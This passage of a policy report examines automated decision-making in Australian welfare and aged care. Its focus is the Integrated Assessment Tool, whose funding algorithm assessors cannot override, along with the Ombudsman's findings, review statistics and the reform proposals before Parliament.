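Agencies also tell the public little about automated decisions. The Information Commissioner examined 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that four disclosed that they automated decisions, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published guidelines.

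Better data may have done more than any of this to prevent another Robodebt. Most employers now report wages through the Single Touch Payroll system, and Services Australia uses the figures to fill in recipients' income reports. Officials therefore have much less reason to guess fortnightly earnings from an annual total.

Accurate wage data does not help if the software applies the wrong law. Brookes's *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports the Commonwealth Ombudsman's finding that two agencies wrongly cancelled more than 1,000 jobseekers' payments because they had not updated their procedures and computer systems after the law changed. The government then promised A$44 million, largely for human decision-makers who would consider each person's circumstances, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

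In October 2026 the employment department said it would resume some of the most severe penalties after changes to its software, guidance and training. Advocates quoted in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) objected that the government had not shown how it had corrected the unlawful decisions. The government could partly answer that objection by publishing how often the new decision-makers refuse to impose a penalty.

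### Aged care: assessors who can't change the result

In November 2025, more than two years after the Royal Commission reported, the Australian government made the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) mandatory for aged-care assessments. An assessor interviews an older person and enters the answers. One algorithm then sets the level of funding for care at home, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. In June 2026, more than 100,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help.

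The assessor can still prepare a support plan and approve some services, but only within the limits set by the algorithm's result. Like the nurses in Arkansas, she has met the person but can't change the funding. The law doesn't let her replace the algorithm's decision, even if she considers it clinically wrong.

Assessors could override results until the Australian Department of Health removed that function. Officials had discussed overrides before the launch. The department's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) includes an email of 14 October 2025 with the subject line "Dot points on override".

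Families and assessors soon complained that the tool gave people too little. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that many people who asked for a reassessment because their health had declined were put at a lower level of support. The department received 834 requests for internal review in the first months. Aged Care Guide gives these outcomes:

| Outcome of review | Cases |
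|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 132 of the 224 decisions they ruled on, or 59 per cent. As with the Michigan appeals, this is not the error rate for all decisions. The figures also don't show how many of the changes increased a person's support.

The IAT combines 11 assessment tools, each with its own errors, and Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* warns that these errors compound. If each tool were right 95 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only about 57 per cent of people. Fewer than 43 per cent of funding levels would be wrong, because many of the errors would be too small to change them. The article also suggests that the algorithm may systematically give less than experts would.

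The Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research body, went further in its November 2026 report *Computer Says No*. According to Tin Tức, the report describes the tool as regularly underestimating people's needs. That may well be true, but no published figure shows how often it happens. Qualified clinicians could measure this by assessing a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's results.

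### The Ombudsman's report and the government's reply

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his investigation on 26 October 2026. He concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he also concluded that the department had misunderstood important parts of the legal rules it had created, and that it might misunderstand them even now. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct.

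EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives the fullest account of the department's defence. The department said that money for aged care was limited and that a standard method shared it out consistently. It cited 22,000 trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments that had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Testing the questions also does not show that the final rules assign the right amount of care based on the answers.

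The argument for consistency is more persuasive, as it was in Arkansas. Anderson also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. Some overrides would therefore be wrong. The department could reduce that risk by checking qualifications, requiring written reasons and auditing a sample of overrides, and still let a qualified assessor correct an obvious error.

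Anderson found that the department had not complied with the Royal Commission's two recommendations on automated decisions. One of them, for a monitoring body, was the whole government's responsibility, so the department could hardly have carried it out alone. Seven months earlier, Katy Gallagher, the minister for the public service, had said that the government had "acted on the Royal Commission findings across the Service".

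The department published the rules for the funding algorithm on 6 October, shortly before Anderson's report. He welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use them to reproduce results. Several other changes are under way or before Parliament:

| Measure | Who could correct a result | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Referral by an assessor | The department, if the result is "clearly incorrect" | Announced in July 2026 |
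| Review in exceptional circumstances | A reviewer, after the assessment | Expected in January 2027 |
| Senate bill on aged care | The assessor | Passed by the Senate but not enacted |
| Kate Chaney's bill | A person with power to override high-risk decisions in any federal agency | Before the House of Representatives |

The first two measures let an assessor or an older person ask for help, but someone else decides, and the older person may have to wait. A Senate committee recommended on 26 November that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). It wanted them to do so during the assessment, while the assessor is still considering the person's circumstances.

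Even then, assessors might hesitate to use the power. They work for organisations that share A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts from the department, according to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. An employer that wants its contract renewed may not welcome an assessor who often increases the department's costs. A law that lets assessors override a result should therefore also stop the department and their employers from penalising them for doing so in good faith.

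Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* on 7 September 2026 to carry out the Royal Commission's two recommendations across the federal government. According to Chaney, it would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions and give people a fast right to review. The Centre for Public Integrity's eight recommendations are similar, and include compulsory audits and an independent body with power to investigate. The government was unlikely to support Chaney's bill while it worked on a bill of its own, according to the Kyabram Free Press article *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*.

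Meanwhile, the government proposed automating more judgments in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. Its 2026 bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including decisions that involve discretion. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner quoted by iTnews, warned that an automated decision would be harder to review under the bill.
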